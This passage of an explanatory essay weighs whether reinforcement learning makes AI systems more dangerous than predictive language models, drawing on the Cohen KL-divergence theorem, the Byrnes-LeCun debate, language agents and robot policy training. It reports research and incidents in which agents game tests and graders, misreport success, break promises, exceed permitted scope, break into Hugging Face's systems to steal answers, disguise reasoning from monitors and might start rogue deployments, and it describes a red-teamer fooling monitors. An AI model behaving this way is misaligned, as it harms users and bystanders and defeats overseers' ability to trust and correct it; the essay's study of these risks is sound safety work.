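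Now suppose the base policy uses a harmful strategy with a probability of one in a million. All other outputs earn the same reward, and the strategy earns 10 more. Tuning multiplies the strategy's weight relative to all other outputs by exp(10/β). With β = 1, this factor is about 22,000, so the relative weight becomes 0.022 and the probability is 0.022/1.022, or about 2%. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 485 million, so the relative weight becomes 485 and the probability is 485/486, or over 99%.

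| β | Factor exp(10/β) | Probability if the base is one in a million | Probability if the base is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 148 | 0.015% | 0.000015% |
| 1 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 0.0022% |
| 0.5 | 485 million | 99.8% | 33% |

The change is abrupt because halving β squares the factor. Rarity in the data helps, as the last column shows, but making a strategy a thousand times rarer cancels out only 6.9β of extra reward. Enough reward can bring back any strategy unless its base probability is exactly zero, and prediction rarely produces zeros.

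The formula describes the best possible policy, which training may never reach. A system has to try a strategy before reward can strengthen it, and a run that samples 100,000 outputs has only about a 10% chance of trying a one-in-a-million strategy. Alparslan and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that RL on checkable answers mostly concentrates probability on solutions the base model already had. A very rare strategy may therefore be safer in practice than the table suggests, unless the system can approach it through smaller steps that each earn some reward.

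Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, the standard way of updating beliefs on evidence, where the base policy is the initial belief and the reward is the evidence. They conclude that RL is a poor framework for understanding how tuning works, because other methods can aim at a similar result. The simplest is to generate answers and throw away the unacceptable ones. This is a problem for a campaign against RL, because a laboratory could stop using RL and still select outputs by score. Whether this selection was dangerous would depend on the score and how strongly the laboratory applied it.

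### Why closeness to a predictor may not be enough

The penalty keeps a tuned policy close to a predictor, but developers mainly want the policy to stay close to the people the predictor imitates. Cohen and colleagues prove that staying close to the predictor does not guarantee this. For example, a predictor might give a 1% probability to an action that a trusted person would never perform, because it has no evidence to rule the action out. A tuned policy that performs the action 1% of the time can then have zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the person.

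Their main theorem concerns an idealised predictor that assigns a weight to every computer program that could be generating a person's actions. Shorter programs start with more weight, which halves with each extra bit of length. For every program that fits the data, another behaves identically until an event E that has not yet happened, and then switches to maximising reward. Past data therefore cannot separate the two. If the switch takes Δ extra bits to write, the switching programs get at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the originals.

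A system trained by RL can exploit this. It waits for E and then behaves as the switching programs would, and the whole change costs at most about Δ bits of divergence, however long the new behaviour lasts. In symbols, for any level of reward v below the maximum, there is a policy π that exceeds it and satisfies

KL(π‖ξ) < c × [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)]

Here ξ is the predictor, and U is the function that adds up the reward. K is the length of the shortest program that specifies whatever is in the brackets, and vξ is v multiplied by the probability the predictor gave to the history so far. d is a small constant, and c converts between units. With a hypothetical total of 20 bits, the switching programs would have about a millionth of the weight, much like the harmful strategy in the table.

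The safe limit on divergence grows extremely slowly with the amount of training data, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring even as more data makes others familiar. Developers of self-driving cars have found this with road conditions.

The silent teacher was a test of this argument. Cohen and colleagues allowed each teacher to diverge from Mixtral by a total of either 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. A nat is a unit of information, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Switching completely to a one-in-a-million strategy requires a divergence of 13.8 nats, so a limit of 20 is more than enough, while a limit of 10 allows a policy to use the strategy about three quarters of the time.

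With 20 nats, the teachers used much of their allowance in the first few turns to establish the silence, and continuing it then used almost none. With 10 nats, they established it only some of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. If they are right, the 10-nat teachers were further from human behaviour than from the model that imitates it. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the untuned Mixtral above the 20-nat teachers 89% of the time and above the 10-nat teachers 85% of the time.

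The experiment supports only part of the argument. The theorem is about a predictor that no computer could run. Its proof relies on the fact that a strategy for maximising reward is simple to describe, but silence is simple for a different reason. The sample was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the teacher had learned too little. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

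As a remedy, they suggest keeping the system close to a more cautious imitator. This imitator would give each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any plausible theory of how the person it imitates behaves. The remaining probability would be the chance that it asks a human for help. If the person would never take some action, and the true theory is among the plausible ones, that action would have zero probability and no reward could raise it. Nobody yet knows a practical way to build such an imitator.

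The comparison with the untuned model matters most for Razied's premise. Before tuning, Mixtral gave silence a small probability and was seldom silent. Training it with reward made silence regular. This supports the view that training for reward is more dangerous than training to predict. It also means developers cannot make a reward maximiser safe just by building it on a predictor.

### Byrnes and LeCun

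In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, AGI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) makes a broader case against RL. He starts by observing that an AI that could run an innovative company for years would not be choosing its actions at random. He thinks there are only two realistic explanations for how it finds actions that work. One is imitation of skilled people. The other is consequentialism, by which he means having desires about the future and searching for actions that fulfil them.

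RL and planning algorithms choose actions by their consequences. Byrnes expects them to be ruthless by default, because their purpose is to maximise an objective by any available means. He expects a rule against lying, for example, to become a rule against getting caught lying. He thinks language models, by contrast, get almost all their abilities from imitating people during pretraining, and those people are mostly not ruthless.

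Byrnes nevertheless does not believe that staying with language models would make superintelligence safe. He argues that imitation can never take an AI far beyond what people already know. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make progress like humanity's, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks only consequentialism could do this reliably, and that its influence would gradually replace whatever the models had learned from people. He concludes that developers will either add it to language models or switch to another kind of AI that has it.

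A commenter objected that RL makes up a growing share of language model training, which makes it less certain that the models' abilities still come mainly from imitation. The commenter also asked whether a model could learn to invent things by imitating human inventors, who pursue goals but also have social instincts. Byrnes replied that models imitate what people know much better than they imitate the process by which people learn. If he is wrong, predictors could become much more capable than he expects without becoming ruthless. If he is right, Razied's proposal would make AI safer mainly by making it less capable, and the comparison at equal capability would not apply to superintelligence.

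Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and now runs AMI Labs, considers language models the less controllable design. In a 2026 interview, reported by the Chinese-language news site 鉅亨網 in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, he called them unsafe by nature. He said they cannot stop making things up, because they predict likely words with no built-in check on whether those words are true. He also said that when they act as agents, nobody can guarantee that they will avoid actions with unforeseen consequences, and mentioned a coding agent that had wrongly deleted the contents of a hard drive. Methods such as RLHF make bad outputs less likely but provide no hard guarantee.

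LeCun's alternative is a system with a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions. Before acting, the system would simulate many sequences of actions, discard any that break its safety constraints, and choose the one that comes closest to achieving its objective. He says the system could not violate these constraints because they are built into how it selects actions. He concedes that the objective could be badly designed or the world model wrong, but he expects engineers to be able to find and correct these errors.

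His later remarks are milder about language models. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers, as 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He also said that AI mostly replays existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. That exception is also a problem for Byrnes, unless the progress in those two fields came from RL rather than imitation. Earlier that month, LeCun blamed recent incidents with rogue agents on badly designed test environments and called them "totally preventable", as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

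Byrnes and LeCun are partly worried about different things. LeCun worries about accidents, because a language model may make a mistake at any moment. Byrnes fears a system that makes few mistakes and is very good at achieving something its designers did not want. LeCun is not defending the reward-trained robot of the 2022 comment either, since his design gets its safety from planning under constraints. But his design also searches for the actions that best satisfy an objective, so it is the kind of system that Byrnes considers ruthless by default.

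They therefore disagree about whether engineers can write objectives and constraints that still hold when a very capable planner searches for ways around them. Such a planner would exploit the flaws LeCun concedes. If the world model wrongly predicts that a harmful plan is harmless, the plan passes the safety check, and the more plans the system considers, the more likely it is to find one like this. Testing can catch the error if it shows up in a simulator or on a small machine, but the CoinRun agent would have passed any test in which the coin was in its usual place.

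## Language models trained and used as agents

Any safety that comes from training a model only to predict lasts only while developers leave the predictor unchanged, and leading developers change it. Bengio's September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* divides the training of today's most advanced models into pretraining and three kinds of RL, which reward correct answers, completed tasks, and behaviour that people approve of.

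### From predictor to agent

RL on correct answers uses problems whose solutions a program can check, such as those in mathematics. The model writes out its private working, called a chain of thought, and then an answer. If it attempts the same equation 16 times and gets it right three times, training makes the text of those three attempts more likely, including the working. Training strengthens whatever habits led to the right answer, so nobody has to show the model how to reason about the equation. The output is still text for a reader, so a model with only this training belongs in the same cell of the grid as o1.

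RL on tasks with tools, which Bengio calls agentic training, applies the same method to actions. For example, a model might issue fifty commands to repair a program and receive a reward of 1 if the program passes its tests at the end. If the repair works, training makes the whole sequence more likely, including early steps such as reading an error log, which brought no reward by themselves. Unlike a prediction in pretraining, each command affects what the model reads next, and training favours commands because of what they lead to.

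Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human approval, though another AI system may replace the human raters. Bengio points out that approval is a vague goal, because it doesn't specify the behaviour developers want, and that a model can score well by flattering or deceiving the raters. RLHF also teaches models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, so it can make an agent safer in some ways but also less honest.

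After all this, the model still only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program carries out its commands and gives it the results:

```
text = instructions + task
while task_unfinished and time_remains:
    command = model(text)
    result = run(command)
    text = text + command + result
```

On the first pass, the model reads the instructions and the task and writes a command. The program runs the command and adds both the command and its result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes another command, so it can try something else if an attempt fails. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models using a loop like this with a 15-minute limit. Unlike Karnofsky's program, which ended by reporting a plan, this one executes each step before any person has seen it.

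The loop works with any language model, as users of GPT-3 found in 2020. RL gives the model practice at finishing tasks inside the loop. A model with both belongs in the grid's cell for reward-trained systems with digital tools, alongside Claude Code. The premise that language models stay tools is therefore false for the leading models. An operator can move one of them back to the text column by removing the loop and showing its output to a person, but the effects of the reward training remain in the network.

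### The case for language agents

This might matter less if language models make unusually safe agents, as the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They estimated that language agents cut the risk of a misalignment catastrophe by about a factor of ten, not counting misuse.

In their account, a language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a written backstory. The program records what the resident observes, then uses the model to identify important memories and write a plan for the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day winning over the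 neighbours.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini based their estimate on one that Joseph Carlsmith published in 2021. Carlsmith split the risk into a chain of claims and estimated the probability of each, assuming that AGI exists and the earlier claims are true.

| Claim | Carlsmith | With language agents |
|---|---|---|
| AGI that rarely seeks power is much harder to build than equally able AGI that often does | 40% | 20% |
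| Some AGI systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 65% | 49% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 20% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| **All four** | **10%** | **1.9%** |

The last row is the product of the four above it. In this version, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini halved two of Carlsmith's probabilities and cut another by a quarter. In a second version, they divided the same two by ten and halved the other, which gives a total of 0.05%. The two versions lower the estimated risk by factors of about 5 and 200, so their overall estimate of a factor of ten is a judgement between the two. They chose the reductions to illustrate how much the risk might fall, and allowed for the chance that people would build something other than language agents.

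Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main reason for thinking that language agents lower the risk is that people can give them goals in words. In 2017, researchers who wanted an RL system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The system learned to flip the red brick over instead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent told to put the red brick on the blue one would not do this, because a model like GPT-4 can identify flipping a brick as a bad way to stack it. In another experiment, an RL system learned to open chests in an environment where keys were scarce, and later collected far more keys than it had chests to open. A language agent could infer that the spare keys were useless.

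They also expect language agents to be easier to supervise. Anyone can read the agent's goal and plan, and a less capable AI could check every plan and block the dangerous ones. They therefore think power-seeking would be much less likely to grow until humanity lost control. They think systems are much less safe if they manipulate physical objects without first putting their plans into words.

Like Razied, they want research to move away from RL agents. But they would rather improve language agents than the plain language models Razied prefers, because they fear that a plain model could develop goals unexpectedly as it became more capable.

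### The model inside the agent

A harmless goal in the agent's files would offer little protection if the model writing the agent's plans had goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought the model would find it very hard to pursue such goals in secret. Nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, and its weights, the numbers inside the network, do not change while the agent runs. It could carry out a long-term plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

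A commenter on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper thought that RLHF had already undermined this argument, because it changes a model's weights according to its behaviour over much longer stretches than a single token. This in effect gives the model information that it will serve as part of an agent, and it could then learn a goal in training that leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that GPT-4 receives prompts from hundreds of thousands of users and retains no memory of them. To manipulate an agent, it would need to recognise which prompts came from that agent, form a plan, and store the plan where it could find it again but observers could not.

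The commenter expected developers to train separate models for use as agents, perhaps with prompts that identified them as agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that they did not count a model trained by RLHF to act by itself as a language agent, and that a less safe design did not refute their claim about a safer one. The commenter accepted this but doubted that people would build the safer design.

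Later practice supports the commenter's doubt. Because developers now run RL on agent tasks, a model can learn beforehand how to behave over a long task, and what it learns is stored in its weights, not in a readable file. The model also doesn't have to guess that it is controlling something. In the standard prompt, Thaman told each model that it had access to a shell, a program that runs computer commands, and where to write its results.

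An experiment on OpenAI's o3 gives some idea of how this training can affect the model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of o3 saved at different points in an RL run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader, the program that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

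| Saved version | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference, which measures how much the model's behaviour depends on what it believes about the grader, grew nearly fivefold between the two versions. The average shift towards the grader also grew across 14 coding tests, though the strength of the trend varied. The results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training, but they support the commenter's point that RL can give the model inside an agent a tendency that nobody wrote into the agent's goal.

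Stating goals in words has also worked less well than the Lego example suggests. In 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI systems, tried different wordings of a task on which AI often cheated. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results, in which the AI cheated 80% of the time with the original wording, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. Reward training can therefore produce a system that understands an instruction but doesn't follow it, contrary to what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assumed.

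Their argument about readable plans has held up better. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR found that the most advanced models still relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so people can probably monitor them by reading it. In Thaman's tests, 72% of cheating episodes came with an explicit rationale in the chain of thought, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would miss the other 28%. Rogero warns that if developers train models on such a monitor's verdicts, the models can learn to disguise their reasoning and keep cheating. The plans are a useful safeguard partly because developers have not yet trained models to make them look good.

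### Long tasks and persistent goals

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, has a more general reason to doubt that capable language models can stay tools. He argued in 2023 that being good at long tasks and having goals are more or less the same thing. In his usage, a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He was describing behaviour, not feelings or the inner workings of a network. It would be natural to say that a blender had a goal if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, though nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples.

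A long project in the real world meets unforeseen obstacles. A system that switched targets at each one would never finish, so a system that finishes reliably must keep returning to the same target. Soares added that this target need not be the one its trainers chose. Evolution selected people for having many descendants, but people ended up wanting things like good food and admiring friends, and then invented birth control. If an AI had picked up the wrong target in a similar way, it would try to get around an attempt to shut it down, as it would any other obstacle.

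One reader asked Soares for a prediction that could prove him wrong and offered their own, a 70% chance that by December 2025 an AI could write a novel that beat a random bookshop novel at least half the time in blind comparisons. If that happened, the reader was 85% confident that an AI about as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it, but did not know how to define that term in a way Soares would accept. Another participant said this was almost the whole disagreement, and that measuring it might take substantial scientific progress. The first reader thought a bet needed only people to judge it, and suggested that AI researchers rate how strongly a system seemed to want things.

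A third participant defined a tool-like system as one that has no unconditional preferences about the outside world, and for which a random sample of behaviour has a negligible chance of being a powerful optimiser that resists correction. A calculator meets this definition even when it is part of a larger machine that does not. The participant thought most pretrained language models met it too, but systems trained by RL on distant rewards did not. The definition doesn't specify how to measure a preference or how powerful an optimiser has to be, so two people could apply it to the same coding agent and disagree.

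Agents have since become much better at long tasks. METR found in early 2026 that they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. Agents also show some of the persistence that Soares described. Rogero reports that when developers block one way of cheating, agents often look for another. In Thaman's tests, cheating was rare when the agent had one or two linked tasks to do, and rose sharply when it had five. The fifth task was also the first whose result the agent could not check for itself, so the rise may have had more to do with checking than with length, which would make it weaker evidence for Soares's view.

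All this persistence is directed at the task at hand. Soares's warning about shutdown applies only to a system whose goal outlasts the task or takes priority over stopping when told. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The evidence therefore supports the link between long tasks and goal-like behaviour more strongly than the conclusion that such systems will resist their operators.

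### How often agents cheat

Thaman's most informative comparison was between two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through RL. V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and the gap was similar in all four kinds of task. RL is the most obvious explanation, but it may not explain the whole gap, since the rest of their post-training also differed.

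Reward training does not always lead to frequent cheating. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose post-training combined RL with other work on safety and helpfulness, never cheated on the standard tasks and cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases on harder versions. Cheating also fell when Thaman restricted the files that agents could read and protected the scoring system. The average rate across all models dropped from 6.5% to 0.8%, and agents succeeded at the tasks almost as often as before.

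The newest models vary even more. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of cheating across 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models whose weights anyone can download were among the worst, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A company that runs such a model itself has to rely on whatever good behaviour the developer built in.

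RL is now a standard part of training such models, so its use alone cannot explain a nearly eightyfold gap. The choice of rewards, the quality of training environments and the amount of safety training probably all contribute. Developers who want a more honest agent therefore have options other than abandoning RL.

Even the lowest of these rates could be a problem in heavy use. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, wants rates very close to zero because agents get such opportunities many times a day. If an agent had a 0.8% chance of cheating at each of 100 independent opportunities, it would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992^100) of cheating at least once.

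The rates also depend heavily on the test. In October 2026, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a benchmark called CheatBench. IT Brew reports in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench, at 11%, compared with 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. The next lowest rate on CheatBench was 39%, and Grok's was 78%. Rates differed widely between developers in both tests, but neither test gives a reliable estimate of how often an agent would cheat in a real office.

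Data from real use are less complete. Rogero cites a study of coding sessions with real users, in which the research organisation Transluce looked for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce judged the behaviour severe in nearly 2% of sessions. Findings differ on whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero finds better evidence that they cheat in more sophisticated ways, so cheating could become less frequent while individual cases become more serious.

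### Incidents and their causes

Cheating rates count small and large offences alike. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined what agents had done in the worst cases and whether they could do anything catastrophic. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited chains of thought, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored these models.

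The accompanying catalogue, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR graded each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent exceeded its permitted scope. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and used deception. In five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled the monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

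The number 44 does not measure how common such behaviour is. METR chose the most interesting of more than 100 successful attempts to cheat in its own tests, and could include outside cases only if someone had noticed and reported them. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from documents Anthropic published about its own models, perhaps only because Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors.

A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Agents in such cases harm people uninvolved in the task for a goal as minor as a better score. This supports the worry that a system can pursue a harmless goal by harmful means, and it means we cannot assume a language model is safe because it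 has no body.

Bengio's essay tries to explain this kind of behaviour. He argues that RL produces systems that search for the actions most likely to achieve their goals, and that they search better when they are larger and trained for longer. The goals may be explicit, such as passing a test, or implicit, such as pleasing raters. He also lists instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, which imitating human writing may reinforce. Agents whose goals overlap also have a reason to communicate and cooperate. Bengio expects the misbehaviour to worsen as capabilities grow, unless developers change how they train their most advanced models.

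He presents this as a set of hypotheses. Højmark and colleagues' results and Thaman's comparison of the DeepSeek models fit the part about reward. The part about self-preservation is harder to test, because either imitation or reward could produce the same behaviour. For the most serious incidents, METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular RL runs reinforced the behaviour. They could look for similar cases in the training data, or remove parts of the data and see whether the behaviour changes. Until someone does this, the link between reward training and any single incident remains an inference.

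### The distance to catastrophe

In Carlsmith's argument, these incidents are relevant mainly to the claim that some inputs will lead AI systems to seek power. Agents have gained access that nobody gave them, though they used it to finish a task and not to keep power. The incidents provide much less evidence for the next claim, that such behaviour could grow until it disempowered humanity, which depends on what agents can do once people try to stop them.

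METR examined a smaller version of this question, whether agents inside an AI company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in early 2026 such agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company had prioritised shutting it down. Agents were still relatively weak at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting what an opponent would do.

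A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Current models have to do their hard thinking in text, which monitors can read, so METR judged that the same attack would be very difficult for them. This protection would disappear if developers switched to models that could reason at length without writing anything down.

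METR's assessment also depended on the companies' cooperation. Each company could withdraw without public notice or remove private information from the report. METR admits that it held back some unflattering claims that were neither central nor solidly defensible. It stands by its conclusions, but they apply to agents from February and March 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

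## How robots learn, and the hazards of acting physically

The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems had no bodies, but the strongest warning in Razied's comment was about robots. Most leading robot policies start as language models, then learn by imitating people, and get reward training last, if at all. They differ from the dangerous robot Razied described, which was a reward maximiser with little in common with a language model.

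### From language model to robot policy

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, and outputs commands for a robot's motors. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, exclude systems in which a language model only picks from a menu of ready-made skills. A VLA has to produce the motor commands itself. In symbols, its policy is

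π(a₁, …, a_H | images, instruction, joint positions)

where a₁ to a_H are the next H commands, known as an action chunk. If a robot takes 50 commands a second, a chunk of 50 covers one second of movement.

Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a language model that can also process images. It has learned from the web what a coffee cup looks like and what people do with one, but it has never controlled a robot arm. Kawaharazuka and colleagues describe starting with such a model as the standard design since RT-2. This approach helps with a shortage of data, because the web has plenty of text and pictures but very few recordings of motor commands.

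Operators then demonstrate the tasks by remote control while a computer records the robot's camera images and the operators' commands. The model learns to predict the commands from the images, so it is still predicting existing data, as in pretraining. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the growth of these recordings from about 130,000 episodes for Google's RT-1 in 2022 to about 10,000 hours for π0 in 2024 and 20,000 hours for LingBot-VLA in 2026. Some developers add videos of people using their hands, which are easier to collect but contain no motor commands.

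Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π∗0.6* that a robot trained by imitation can be no better than its demonstrations and that its errors compound. If the gripper ends up two centimetres from anywhere an operator put it, the robot's next prediction is less reliable and may take the gripper further off course. Many developers therefore let the robot practise with RL, in a simulator or on real hardware. A simulator can repeat a movement many times in seconds, as Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* explains, whereas practice on hardware requires a robot and happens in real time.

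### A robot arm that practises

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Shanghai AI Lab ran RL directly on real robot arms in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*. They gave the arms four tasks: scooping rice into a cooker, unfolding a mat, moving a bowl from a tray to a plate, and sweeping rubbish off a table into a bin. Their model, VLAC, can control an arm and estimate the arm's progress.

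VLAC is based on a vision-language model called InternVL. To turn it into a judge, Zhai and colleagues showed it pairs of images from more than 4,000 hours of recordings of people and robots, and trained it to estimate how much closer the second image was to the end of the task. They took the correct answers from the timing of the recordings. In a recording of T frames, the score for moving from frame i to frame i + Δ is

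c = Δ / (T − i)

Going from frame 20 to frame 60 of a 100-frame recording therefore scores 40/80, or half the work that remained. If the later image comes first, the score is negative. This scoring method works only if the person or robot in the recording keeps making progress, so Zhai and colleagues used successful and efficient recordings. They scored a pair as zero if the two images barely differed or if the task description belonged to a different recording.

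They then made nearly 100 demonstrations by remote control and trained a smaller version of the model on them to serve as the policy. The policy outputs its movements as text. One line might move the gripper 47 millimetres along one axis, 19 along another and 66 upwards, turn it by a few degrees and keep it closed. A template supplies the labels and units, and the model generates the tokens for the numbers, so the arm's action space is part of a language model's vocabulary.

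During practice, the arm sends an image to a server, which replies with a movement in about a tenth of a second. The larger judge compares images from before and after the movement and gives a reward, which is positive for progress and negative for a setback. It also decides when the task is finished. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that developers also use to tune language models, then updates the policy by maximising the average of

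min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

Here A is the advantage, or how much better the movement turned out than expected, and ρ is the movement's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a movement with a probability of 10% turned out better than expected. Raising its probability above 12% would not improve the objective any further, which limits how much one lucky attempt can change the policy in a single update.

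The success rate rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. If it rose steadily, about 80 of those attempts failed, which matters little when the worst outcome is spilled rice. In some runs, human operators guided the arm's exploration by supplying extra demonstrations or starting it from positions where it often failed. The average final success rate was 88% without this help and 98% with it. Zhai and colleagues also found that if an arm went too long without succeeding, its policy quickly got worse and almost never recovered.

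Each of these single-task rates is based on ten trials. An arm with a true success rate of 70% would succeed at least nine times out of ten in about 15% of such tests. The overall improvement is too large to be due to chance, but the differences between the kinds of human help could be due to chance.

On the bowl task, eight arms practising in parallel reached 80% success in about 25 minutes, after 64 attempts each, while two arms took about two hours and 325 attempts each. The total number of attempts differed much less, at 512 for eight arms and 650 for two.

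The reward in this system comes from a model's assessment of two photographs, which makes reward hacking possible. The reward also doesn't account for anything the photographs don't show. For example, an arm pressing dangerously hard on a mat may look the same as one pressing gently.

### Longer tasks and larger fleets

Amin and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied reward training to harder jobs. Their model π∗0.6 makes espresso with a commercial machine, folds laundry and assembles cardboard boxes. It combines Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter Google model that reads text and images, with an 860-million-parameter "action expert" that produces 50 motor commands a second. Before it moves, the model writes its next step, such as "pick up the coffee cup".

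The reward is −1 for every time step until the task ends, with a large penalty for failure, so a robot scores best by finishing the task quickly. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain. The program labels an action "good" if the robot then did sufficiently better than predicted. The policy trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is deployed, the program always supplies the "good" label.

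An example shows why this works. Suppose a robot picks up shirts by the collar 20% of the time and by the sleeve 80% of the time, and 90% of collar grips but only 15% of sleeve grips are labelled good. Collar grips then make up 0.18/(0.18 + 0.12), or 60%, of all the good grips. A policy that imitates good grips will use the collar 60% of the time, three times as often as before. Training the policy to predict good grips therefore has the effect of rewarding them. Amin and colleagues derive their method from a formula closely related to the exponential one that describes the reward tuning of language models.

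On some of the hardest tasks, the training more than doubled the number of jobs the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. People still judged whether each attempt had succeeded and sometimes took control to correct a mistake.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes one of the year's strongest results, which came from a fleet of 96 robots with a shared policy. The policy, a version of π0, first learned from human demonstrations and corrections. After that, people only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. When a robot failed, the program took up to three seconds of observations from just before the failure and searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then gave the policy extra training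 on what the successful robots had done at those moments.

The final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials on five tasks, with 120 trials per task on robots that had supplied none of the training data. On the phone-packing task, failures fell from 25 in 120 trials to 2. This isn't strictly RL, because the policy only imitates recorded actions, but success determines which actions it imitates.

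Laboratories also have a reason to use RL itself. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, trained robot policies on many tasks at once and tested them on tasks that had not been part of this training. They compared three methods:

- training the policy to imitate its own successful attempts;
- leaving the policy as it was, but sampling several actions and carrying out the one that a learned critic scored highest;
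- training the policy to produce actions that the critic scores highly.

Training towards the critic's scores improved performance on new tasks the most, and imitating successes improved it the least. The gains grew with the number and variety of training tasks. A robot can therefore apply what it learns from reward to tasks it was never rewarded for. A robot that samples actions and carries out the best one is following Karnofsky's loop with `execute` as the last step.

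### What robots can and cannot do in late 2026

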